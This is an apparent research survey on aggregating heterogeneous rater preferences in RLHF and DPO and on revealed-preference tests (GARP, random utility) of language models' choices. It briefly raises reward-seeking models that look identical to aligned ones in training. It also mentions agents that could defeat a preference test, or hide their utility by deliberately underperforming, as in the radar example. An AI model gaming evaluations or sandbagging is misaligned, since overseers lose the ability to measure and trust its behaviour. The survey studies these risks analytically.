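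RLHF has weaker guarantees, as this table for a β of 5 shows.

| Method | Worst case with no penalty for drift | Worst case with a penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF | More than 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make RLHF worse because it may rule out the best answers. Suppose 97% of raters value answer a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model therefore scores b above a. If the starting model almost never writes c, the penalty keeps the trained model from learning to write it, and training pushes the model toward b, even though b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is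 0.19. With a β of 10 and suitably adjusted groups, a can have 500 times the average utility of b.

The same results apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. These figures are all worst cases, and real groups of raters may be much easier to serve. But the lower bound applies to RLHF and Nash learning even when each rater makes several comparisons, so to do better, developers would need a method that uses how each person's choices are related.

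### Should average utility be the target?

These results assume that average utility is the right target, which is open to dispute. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies this target with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

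Neither the theorem nor people's choices between answers determine what the weights should be. In the example with an average utility of −0.2, the utilities of 1 and −3 are in units of the raters' noise. Choice frequencies do not separate a large utility gap from a small amount of noise, so the minority may care three times as much as the majority, or they may care equally and choose with a third of the noise. In the second case, the average utility would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the reward model's positive score for the answer would be correct. The claim that RLHF neglects people with strong preferences therefore assumes that everyone is equally noisy.

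Even if we could compare utilities between people, we might care about more than their average. If the minority lost 2 instead of 3, the answer's average utility would be +0.1, but a rule that nobody may lose more than 1 would still exclude it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize average welfare subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups, and how to protect whoever is worst off.

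Such rules require a zero point for each person, which comparisons alone don't provide. Adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities would change none of their choices, but it could change who counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages rank the answers the same way for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues set a zero point by measuring each person's welfare relative to a model that picks between the options at random. Shirali and colleagues use the plain average, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and note that policymakers might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

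### Adding assumptions

Developers who want to recover average utility can recover more of it by assuming more about how raters differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that individual raters' utility gaps between two answers are spread symmetrically around the average gap. Under this assumption, the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons has the higher average utility, as it does with symmetric noise in a single chooser.

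The sign estimator selects the utility function that agrees with the most individual choices. It resembles Manski's maximum score method, and its error also shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. The standard fit can be wrong even when raters are spread symmetrically, because it gives too little weight to those with strong preferences.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated raters modeled on real people, without making the raters' preferences symmetric. They measured the angle between the estimated and true average preferences, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The estimator reduced this angle from 63° to 41°, and reduced the share of comparisons on which the fitted utility disagreed with the population's average preference from 12% to 8%.

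The sign estimator does not help in the two-type example. There, 70% of raters are 1.2 above the average of −0.2 and 30% are 2.8 below it, which is far from symmetric. The answer wins 52.6% of its comparisons, so the sign estimator would favor it too. Symmetry is least plausible in cases like the Pell Grant, where a few people have much more at stake than everyone else.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops a different assumption, that the link is logistic. One of its methods tries different versions of the language model. For each version, it works out the rewards that would make that version optimal, then finds the increasing link that best fits the comparisons. It keeps the version with the best fit. This can work because the developer doesn't need to know the unit of reward. A limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point determines how strongly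 to act on the rewards, so only their relative sizes matter.

Kallus shows that, as in the earlier case of a common but unknown link, sufficiently varied comparisons determine these relative sizes if each prompt has at least three possible answers. The method also requires the versions considered to include the best permitted model, and a single link to apply to every rater and prompt. It therefore protects against choosing the wrong shape for the noise, but not against disagreements that are sharper for some answers than others.

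In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) consider noise that varies between prompts. As with a single chooser, binary choices on a given prompt then identify only the reward gap divided by that prompt's noise scale.

This makes the model learn too little from confusing prompts compared with clear ones, even though the reward model ranks the answers within each prompt correctly. With a penalty strength of 1, standard training multiplies the model's initial odds between two answers by e raised to the reward gap, so a true gap of 2 should multiply the odds by 7.4. If a confusing prompt doubles the noise scale from 1 to 2, a reward model that ignores the extra noise fits a gap of 1, which multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

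Raters could help by also saying how much better the preferred answer is. Khorasani and colleagues work out when such strength ratings would reveal the noise scale for a prompt, if the ratings are converted into known margins in units of reward. In their model, each comparison has a score equal to the reward gap minus the margin, all divided by the noise scale. Suppose a is preferred to b, b to c, and a to c, each with a margin of 1. If we add the scores for a over b and b over c, then subtract the score for a over c, the rewards cancel and leave −1 divided by the noise scale. If the margin for a over c were 2, the margins would cancel too, and the scale would remain unknown.

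This shows what is possible in principle, but it assumes the scores are known, and in practice raters provide only choices and strength ratings. Most prompts in the training data also had only one pair of answers, which is never enough. The paper therefore estimates noise scales by pooling data across prompts, and it doesn't claim these estimates equal the raters' true noise. A separate reward model scored answers from the paper's best method above answers from ordinary DPO about two thirds of the time. That method also used strength ratings and adjusted for length, so the improvement doesn't show how accurate the noise scales were.

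### Asking raters for more

Collecting different data may be safer than adding assumptions. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what one can infer from a win rate about why raters disagree. A 50–50 split has at least three possible explanations. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may always prefer one answer and half the other, or all of them may see a tie and pick one only because the form requires it.

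Two changes to the form would distinguish these cases:

| Reason for a 50–50 split | Same rater gives a different answer when asked again | Raters who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden ties | 50% | 100% |

The right response to an even split between raters depends on its cause. Developers could average out noise, offer different versions of the model to groups with lasting disagreements, and ask for more information about ties. Lopsided results are ambiguous too. If raters who see a tie pick at random, a 73% win rate is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 54% of raters seeing a tie.

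Saravanan and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement among raters is proportional to how much more often two different raters disagree than one rater disagrees with themselves. In the example with an average utility of −0.2, two randomly chosen raters disagree 49.9% of the time, but a single rater gives different answers to the same question only 30.2% of the time. If all raters valued the answer at 0.10, both figures would be 49.9%. Asking each rater twice would therefore distinguish the two populations, even though they have the same win rate.

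The method assumes that a rater's first and second answers are linked only by their underlying preference. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data, so it isn't clear how large this effect would be with real raters.

Estimating average utility takes more repeats. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that raters have logistic noise of a known scale and answer each repeated question independently. With few repeats, estimates of each rater's utility gap from their own choices are biased, and averaging them over more raters doesn't remove the bias.

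One of their solutions uses the sums H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. If a rater picks one answer over another in W of d comparisons, the estimated utility gap between the two answers is H(W) − H(d − W), in units of the noise scale. On average, this estimate equals the first d terms of an infinite series for the true gap. The bias comes from the omitted terms, which shrink exponentially as d grows.

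The next table applies this estimate to the same two types of rater, with unlimited raters of each type.

| Times each rater answers the question | Estimated average utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 |
| 4 | +0.07 |
| 7 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −0.01 |
| 20 | −0.13 |
| 50 | −0.19 |

The estimate first gets the sign right at eight repeats. Most of the error comes from the minority, because it takes many repeats to tell a rater who picks an answer 5% of the time from one who never picks it.

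Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats per rater needed to rank the options correctly grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. This many repeats is enough, and no method can use fewer in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats per rater, but the method above then needs about four times as many raters. The obvious approach, which confines each rater's estimate to the possible range, would also need at least about four times as many repeats per rater.

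Existing datasets contain far fewer repeats than this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. Someone who reads the same two answers eight times is also unlikely to judge them afresh every time.

Another approach is to ask several types of rater the same question once and use only the unanimous results. Shirali and colleagues show that, under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of unanimity for one answer over the other equal the sum of the raters' utility gaps. If seven raters on a panel of ten gain 1 from an answer and three lose 3, the gaps add up to −2, so the panel is 7.4 times as likely to reject the answer unanimously as to accept it unanimously. The unanimous results correctly show that the average gap is negative, but only about one panel in 10,000 would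 be unanimous.

With fewer types of rater, unanimity is more common. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and found that training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they prove that, with more than three types, a method like DPO can be certain to find the best model with enough data only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree.

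Developers could also show each rater three answers at once. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) point out that when raters compare two answers at a time and half of them have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every answer wins 50% of its comparisons, however strong those preferences are.

Asking raters to choose among three answers can distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose half of the raters value a short, a medium and a long answer at −2, 0 and 2, and the other half value them at 2, 0 and −2. Only 12% of raters would pick the medium answer from all three, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Larger menus also help with the population that Gölz and colleagues constructed. The special answer wins exactly half of its pairwise comparisons, but raters choose it 38%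 of the time from a menu of three and choose each of the other two 31% of the time.

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier econometrics result to show that, with unlimited raters, one choice among three answers from each rater can identify the whole distribution of preferences. This requires varied enough answers and assumes logistic noise and utilities that are weighted sums of known features. As with mixtures of rankings, the choices would not be enough without such assumptions. If the assumptions are right, developers can learn how raters differ without identifying them or asking anyone the same question twice.

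### What raters believe about the model

Raters who want the same thing may still choose differently because they have different beliefs about what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a rater who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the longer one.

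In this model, raters judge an action by how well they expect the AI system to perform after taking it. Suppose success on the cliff road is worth 1, a crash is worth −1 and the longer road is worth 0. The cliff road has an expected value of 0.8 for a rater who thinks the car has a 90% chance of success, and −0.4 for one who thinks the chance is 30%. With a noise scale of 0.5, the first rater picks the cliff road 83% of the time and the second 31% of the time. A reward model that ignored beliefs would treat this as a difference in how much the raters value the outcomes.

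In an experiment with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues also found that changing raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, the trained agent usually did best when raters' beliefs were close to what it could actually achieve after training, and often did worse when raters assumed it would act perfectly.

Similar effects seem likely for language models. A rater may prefer that a model explain how to fix a database instead of fixing it, because they expect the model to make mistakes. If the model later becomes more reliable, training on those comparisons will still make it hold back, although the rater might now prefer it to act.

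Even a reward model that corrected for all of this would describe only the raters and the training target, not the trained language model's goals. A model whose goal is to give raters what they want and a model whose only goal is to score high would give the same answers, and get the same rewards in training, whenever the answers raters want also score highest. Distinguishing them therefore requires evidence about the model's own behavior.

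## Testing whether choices fit any utility function

The methods described so far assume that a chooser has utilities or rankings and try to recover them. Before inferring goals from an AI system's behavior, a researcher may want to test that assumption. Economists have an exact test for choosers who spend a budget at changing prices. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to language models, which often score higher than people do.

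### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an agent has $9 to spend on apples and loaves of bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys 1 apple and 4 loaves, or (1, 4) for short. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys (4, 1). Each time, it spends $9, and the other bundle would cost only $6.

If more of either good is always better, the agent must prefer (1, 4) to (4, 1), because it bought (1, 4) when it could have had (4, 1) plus $3 worth of extra food. By the same reasoning, its purchase of (4, 1) means it prefers (4, 1) to (1, 4), and no utility function can represent both preferences.

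The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions. A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the agent bought x when y cost the same or less. Bundle x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never bought y when x was cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it fits some utility function for which more is better. The theorem also provides a way to construct one. For each purchase t, the researcher looks for a utility u_t and a positive number λ_t, which is roughly the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

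u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

In the example, the inequalities have no solution. The bundle not chosen is always $3 cheaper, so they require the utility of (4, 1) to be both below and above that of (1, 4).

Now suppose the agent buys (5, 2) when apples are cheap and (2, 5) when bread is cheap. Each bundle costs $9, and the other would have cost $12. With both λs set to 1, the inequalities hold as long as the two utilities differ by at most 3. If both utilities are zero, one utility function that fits is

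U(apples, loaves) = min(apples + 2 × loaves, 2 × apples + loaves) − 9.

When apples are cheap, a bundle costs apples + 2 × loaves, so no bundle the agent can afford has a utility above zero. The bundle it bought, (5, 2), has a utility of zero, so it is a best choice. The same argument works when bread is cheap.

### Passing leaves many utilities

The inequalities for (5, 2) and (2, 5) have many other solutions. Giving (2, 5) a utility of 2 and (5, 2) a utility of 0 works, and so does the reverse. The agent passes the test, but its purchases don't even show which of the two bundles it prefers, because it never bought one when it could afford the other.

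Observing choices from more budgets would narrow the set of preferences that fit. In 1978 the economist Andreu Mas-Colell gave conditions under which adding budgets eventually leaves only one. The budgets must come to cover every combination of prices and income, the preference must be continuous and favor mixtures over extremes, and purchases must not change too abruptly with income. The choices then determine how the agent ranks all bundles, but not how much better one is than another. Mas-Colell's result also assumes that the agent makes no errors.

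Finite data can't test some properties of a utility function. Krishnamurthy, who uses Afriat's theorem to infer what a radar is maximizing, notes that if the data fit any utility function that rises with quantity, they also fit one that is continuous and concave (has diminishing returns). So a researcher can't learn from such data that an agent's true utility has jumps or increasing returns.

### Measuring the size of a violation

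GARP gives only a pass or a fail. Afriat later introduced an efficiency index that measures how serious the violations are. Under this index, a bundle y counts as affordable when the agent chose x only if y cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear, or the limit of such values, so an agent with no violations scores 1. In the opening example, each rejected bundle cost $6 when the agent spent $9, so the index is 2/3.

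Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can be 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent buys (1, 4) when apples are cheap and (3, 3) when bread is cheap. At the first set of prices both bundles cost $9, and at the second (1, 4) costs only $6. These choices violate GARP, but even a tiny reduction in e removes the comparison between the equally priced bundles, and without it there is no violation. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, because exact ties then have zero probability.

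The efficiency index also depends on the worst contradiction, so one slip can lower it a lot. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest share of choices that a researcher must discard to make the rest consistent. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) shows how to compute it efficiently. If an agent makes 25 purchases and the only contradiction is between (1, 4) and (4, 1), discarding either purchase removes it. The Houtman–Maks index is then 4%, which looks like a minor lapse, while the efficiency index is still 2/3.

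Researchers can use the same approach to test stricter theories. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) calculates how far budgets must shrink before a person's choices fit some utility function, and how much further budgets must shrink before the choices fit expected utility. The difference measures how much worse the choices fit expected utility than utility maximization in general.

### Noise and random choosers

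An agent that has a utility function but makes errors will sometimes fail the test, so a failure doesn't show that an agent has no utility function. Suppose an agent would maximize its utility by spending half its money on each good, but the share it spends on the cheaper good is normally distributed around that half with a standard deviation of one sixth. At the prices above, a pair of purchases violates GARP only if the agent spends less than a third of its money on apples when apples are cheap and less than a third on bread when bread is cheap. Each has a probability of 16%, so a single pair violates GARP 2.5% of the time.

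If the researcher offers each budget ten times, the chance of at least one violation rises to 68%. More data makes a noisy agent more likely to fail the test, even if its preferences and noise stay the same, because there are more opportunities for two errors to conflict.

Passing may also mean little, because some tests are easy to pass by chance. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed comparing the agent with simulated choosers that pick a random point on each budget. With one purchase from each of the two budgets above, a random chooser fails only if it spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper good both times. The chance of that is one in three for each purchase, so it passes 8 times in 9. With ten purchases from each budget, it passes only about 3% of the time.

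Adding goods makes the test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible behavior that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% pass with three.

Random choices are less likely to contradict utility maximization when there are more goods, because a contradiction requires at least one bundle that would have been unusually cheap at the prices on another occasion. With two goods, random spending often falls mostly on one of them, and that one may happen to be cheap on another occasion. With 20 goods, random spending is spread over so many goods that the bundle's cost on other occasions is usually close to the average.

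Using price variation similar to that in Denver grocery data, Crawford and Tian find that with 25 budgets, more than 90% of random behavior passes the test once there are 14 goods. With 20 goods, 95% passes even with 50 budgets. Choosing the 25 budgets carefully lowers the pass rate, but 60% still passes with 20 goods.

Extra assumptions can help the test detect random behavior. With 24 goods and ten budgets, nearly all random behavior passes. If the researcher assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that preferences within each group don't depend on the other groups, at most 7% passes. But an agent that fails this stricter test may still have a utility function in which preferences within a group depend on the other groups.

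Andrews suggests that GARP may be a stricter test in richer settings, where researchers can collect far more data from language models than from people. Adding budgets does make the test stricter, but adding goods weakens it. With a fixed number of questions, a researcher would get a stricter test from two or three goods than from a realistic shopping list.

### A test that allows for noise

A fair test of a noisy chooser is whether its choice frequencies fit any random utility model. The simplest violation is an option that is chosen more often after other options are added to the menu. Suppose a chooser picks a from {a, b} 50% of the time and from {a, b, c} 60% of the time. Every ranking that puts a above both b and c also puts a above b, so no mixture of rankings can produce these frequencies. The subtraction used earlier to recover shares of rankings would give the ranking cab a share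 of 50% − 60% = −10%.

*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) explains regularity, the rule that an option's share cannot rise when the menu grows. Regularity is much weaker than IIA, which would also forbid many falls in that share. With three options and data from every menu, regularity is the only requirement for a random utility model, but with four or more options there are other requirements.

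McFadden and Marcel Richter stated the full requirement as the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. It applies to any list of events such as "the chooser picks b from {a, b}", including lists that repeat an event. The probabilities of the listed events must not add up to more than the largest number of them that a single ranking could produce. In the example, the chooser picks b from {a, b} with probability 50% and a from {a, b, c} with probability 60%. No single ranking produces both choices, so the total should be at most 100%, but it is 110%.

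In *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, Stoye (2019) proves in one paragraph that frequencies satisfy this axiom for every such list exactly when some random utility model fits them. Each ranking determines a choice from every menu, and the frequencies from a mixture of rankings are a weighted average of those choices. The possible averages form a solid shape with flat sides, and each side corresponds to a list of events. Frequencies outside the shape lie beyond at least one side, which means the probabilities of the events on that side's list add up to more than the axiom allows.

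Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a statistical test of whether choices from budgets could come from a mixture of utility functions. They divide each budget into segments where it crosses the others, because revealed preference depends only on which segment a choice falls in. They list every combination of segments that a consistent chooser could pick, find the mixture of these that comes closest to the observed frequencies, and check whether the remaining distance is larger than sampling error would explain. In data on British household spending, no mixture fitted exactly, but the distance was small enough to be sampling error.

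A consistent chooser facing the apple and bread budgets can spend less than a third of its money on the cheaper good in at most one of them. The frequencies of doing so on the two budgets therefore can't add up to more than 100%. The noisy agent's frequencies add up to 32%, so it passes this test, even though it usually violates GARP when it makes ten purchases from each budget.

The random chooser also passes, with a total of 67%. On ordinary menus, a chooser that picks every option equally often always passes, because an equal mixture of all rankings produces the same frequencies. GARP can reject random choosers but also rejects noisy agents with a utility function, while the stochastic test accepts both. A researcher who wants evidence that an AI system has preferences needs to show both that its choices fit a random utility model and that they are far from random.

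### Budget experiments on language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first such experiment. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets. For each budget, it divided 100 points between two goods that differed in how much a point would buy. Depending on the set, the goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for another person, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set 100 times at a temperature of zero and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

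GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the goods, while 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated it. The table shows average efficiency indexes, including those for two variations in how the researchers presented the budgets.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with prices reworded | GPT-3.5 with 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
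| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The reworded prices were in points per unit instead of units per point. The budgets were identical, so an agent with settled preferences about meat and tomatoes should have bought the same amounts. People's scores also fell with some of these changes, but less than the model's.

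In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the investment and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 on both. They scored about as well when the researchers replaced open answers with a list of options, which suggests that GPT-3.5's weakness with listed options was partly due to limited capability. Two small models did worse. On the investment task, listing options lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.953 to 0.853, and putting all 25 questions in one prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.980 to 0.739. The researchers didn't test rewording the prices, so it isn't clear whether newer models still have that problem.

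These models are old by 2026 standards, and later work has mostly used GARP for other purposes. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) trained Chronos-2, a forecasting model, on simulated shoppers whose purchases satisfied GARP, then used it to predict the choices of 154 real people. Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP over 50 budgets with three goods, and the average index for all 154 was 0.870. The training still reduced prediction errors by 17% to 31%, depending on how far ahead the model had to predict. A utility function can therefore be a useful approximation for people who fail the test, although some of the improvement may come simply from learning that purchases respond to prices.

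Those people averaged 0.870, well below the 0.963 to 0.985 in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the two groups faced different numbers of goods and budgets. A model's score can be compared with a person's only if both did the same task.

Andrews proposes using the efficiency index to evaluate language models and to train them by penalizing low scores. One advantage is that nobody has to decide which answers are right. The test is also complete, meaning that if a set of purchases passes, no other test of the same purchases could show that they don't fit a utility function. But Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't guarantee good behavior, since a model could pursue a terrible objective with perfect consistency.

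### What could explain a high score?

The fact that a model at a temperature of zero gives the same answer every time doesn't explain these scores, because repeating answers to the same question doesn't make answers to different questions consistent. A model that assigned a fixed but arbitrary purchase to each budget would repeat its answers perfectly and would almost certainly violate GARP over 25 budgets. Chen and colleagues also found similar scores at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and Wang and colleagues found no effect of temperature for any of their four models.

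A better explanation may be that the models follow a simple arithmetic rule. Splitting the points evenly between the two goods every time gives a perfect score without any attention to prices, because it maximizes a utility equal to the product of the two quantities. Putting all the points into whichever good is cheaper also gives a perfect score, because it maximizes the total number of units.

Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of problem by checking whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. The correlation between relative quantities and relative prices was −0.95 or stronger for all four pairs of goods. But splitting the points evenly between two goods would give a correlation of exactly −1, because the same number of points buys fewer units at a higher price.

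Their estimates of the model's preferences are more informative. They fitted a utility of the form w × x^ρ + (1 − w) × y^ρ, or one that ranks bundles the same way, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. A chooser with w and ρ both 0.5 splits its points between the goods in proportion to how much of each a point buys, so it spends two thirds of its points on meat if a point buys twice as much meat as tomatoes. For GPT-3.5, w was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52 for all four pairs of goods. For people, w ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98.

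GPT-3.5 therefore treated money now and money later almost exactly as it treated meat and tomatoes, and it gave almost as much weight to another person's money as to its own. It seems more likely that the model divided the points by a rule that had little to do with the goods themselves than that it had nearly the same preferences about all of them. A rule that depended on how the prices were written would also explain why rewording them made its choices so much less consistent.

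The models may also have learned such rules, or economic theory itself, from textbooks and published experiments. Buchanan and Foster likewise find that language models can be consistent about economic content and still be influenced by irrelevant features of the question. Consistency within one conversation is even weaker evidence. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, each question came with the earlier questions and answers, so a model could reuse the rule behind its earlier answers.

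A stricter test would pool answers from separate conversations that word the prices in different ways, then check GARP on all the answers together. Andrews recommends counting contradictions between different wordings of the same problem as violations. A model that followed a different rule for each wording might pass each test taken separately but fail the combined one.

### Are prompts real budgets?

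In Afriat's theorem, the agent gets what it buys and gives up what it doesn't. A language model that divides 100 imaginary points between meat and tomatoes receives no food. Wang and colleagues told their models that one round would be selected at random for payment, but removing this instruction made no substantial difference to the scores. People also answer hypothetical questions, but their answers can refer to their experience of wanting and eating food.

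The test also depends on the assumption that more is better. Krishnamurthy points out that a constant utility function would make any choice optimal, which is why the theorem excludes it. If a language model has no preferences about imaginary tomatoes, every way of dividing the points is optimal. Its choices could then violate GARP without being mistakes, or satisfy it without revealing a preference.

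Some studies replace imaginary purchases with questions closer to what people want to know about AI. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) asks models the same moral questions repeatedly with different, overlapping sets of permitted answers, then applies GARP and the efficiency index to the answers. But the researcher must decide how the permitted sets correspond to budgets, and it is less obvious what counts as "more" of a moral answer than as more food.

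The budget would be less artificial if it came from a real limit. For example, an AI agent working on two tasks might have a fixed allowance of computing time or tool calls, and a researcher could vary how much of it each task uses. The agent's allocation would then affect how well it does each task. This is closer to Krishnamurthy's radar, which has to respond under a constraint that affects its performance. But an agent that knew about the test could defeat it. Krishnamurthy also studies how a radar can hide its utility function by deliberately acting less intelligently than it could.

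### Testing random utility in language models

The largest test so far uses menus instead of budgets. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) told GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose an Apple Watch to buy for themselves. They used 18 watches and 8,807 menus, including every pair and every set of three. Each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order each time.

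There are 6.4 quadrillion ways to rank 18 watches, so the researchers could not check every ranking. They used inequalities that generalize the subtraction above and treated the choice frequencies for menus they had not offered as unknowns. This reduced the problem to a few million numbers, and the test took about two minutes for each model. Existing methods had not finished after 24 hours.

No random utility model fitted either set of choices. The distance to the nearest one was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, far more than sampling error could explain. If these distances were spread evenly over all the menus, they would equal a shift from one watch to another on every menu of about 10 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and about 5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

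DeepSeek V4 Flash's smaller distance might be partly due to its more random answers, so it does not show that the model has better-formed preferences. Mixing random answers into any AI model's choices brings its choice frequencies closer to those of a random utility model, because a completely random chooser fits a random utility model perfectly. The confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues report imply that two answers to the same menu would differ about 70% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Flash and a little under half the time for GPT-6 Luna.

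The models may still have preferences about watches despite the rejection, because a chooser with one fixed ranking can also fail the test. Suppose a chooser always prefers watch a to b and b to c, but considers only the first two watches on the list. It never picks b from {a, b}. From {a, b, c} in random order, it picks b whenever a comes last, which is a third of the time. No random utility model allows the share of b to rise from 0% to 33% when c is added. People produce similar violations through choice overload, when a long menu makes them fall back on a default option. Both models had to reply with only a number, which may have made it harder for them to compare the watches on long menus carefully.

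Violating strong stochastic transitivity does not rule out every random utility model, because mixtures of rankings can violate it too, as the earlier cycle of four rankings did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that language models' pairwise choices violate this condition in nearly all the cases it tests, and treats this as evidence against every random utility model. But the language models may still be switching between several consistent rankings.

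## Reading utilities from a language model's choices

When a language model answers with a single token, its choices follow the logit model exactly, with token scores in place of utilities. Buchanan and Foster prove this by showing that the usual sampling rule gives the same answer probabilities as adding independent Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total.

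### Why a perfect fit proves so little

The logit formula fits just as well when the question has nothing to do with preferences. Suppose a researcher asks whether Denver (A) or Louisville (B) has more people, and the model's token score for A is 1 higher than its score for B. At a temperature of 1, the model picks Denver 73% of the time, as a logit chooser with a utility gap of 1 would. But the gap reflects what the model has learned about the two cities, so it isn't evidence that the model wants Denver to be bigger. The formula would also fit a network with random weights, because some set of scores can reproduce any nonzero choice probabilities on a single menu.

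The scores for a single menu can't be inconsistent either, because any set of numbers has an order. Inconsistency can only appear between questions, for instance when the researcher swaps the labels, rewords the request or adds a third option. Buchanan and Foster treat each token score as κ × V plus a constant, where V is the utility of the option that the token stands for and κ converts utility into score units. The constant may differ between prompts, because it cancels within a menu, but κ and V must stay the same. This is an assumption about the model that could be false, whereas the logit formula holds for any set of scores.

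### Six checks on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested the claim in June 2026 on twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five were proprietary, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most questions offered two portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%.

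The researchers showed the pairs in both orders to separate content from position. Suppose the score for A is 2.5 above the score for B when portfolio x comes first, and 0.5 above it when portfolio y comes first. Half the difference, 1.0, is the model's lean toward x. Half the sum, 1.5, is its lean toward whatever comes first and carries the label A. Pooling the answers from both orders would understate the lean toward x. The model would pick x 92% of the time when x comes first and 38% of the time when y does, for a pooled frequency of 65%. Without position bias, a lean of 1.0 would give 73%.

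The table shows the six checks, each with a top score of 1.

| Check | What a stable chooser would do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
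| Transitivity | Favor a over c, having favored a over b and b over c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Split evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| IIA | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third joins that is worse than both | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The transitivity scores are high. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95, while a model that decided the third comparison by coin flip would score 0.5. Monotonicity and continuity are easier to satisfy, since they mainly require the model to pick a portfolio that is plainly better.

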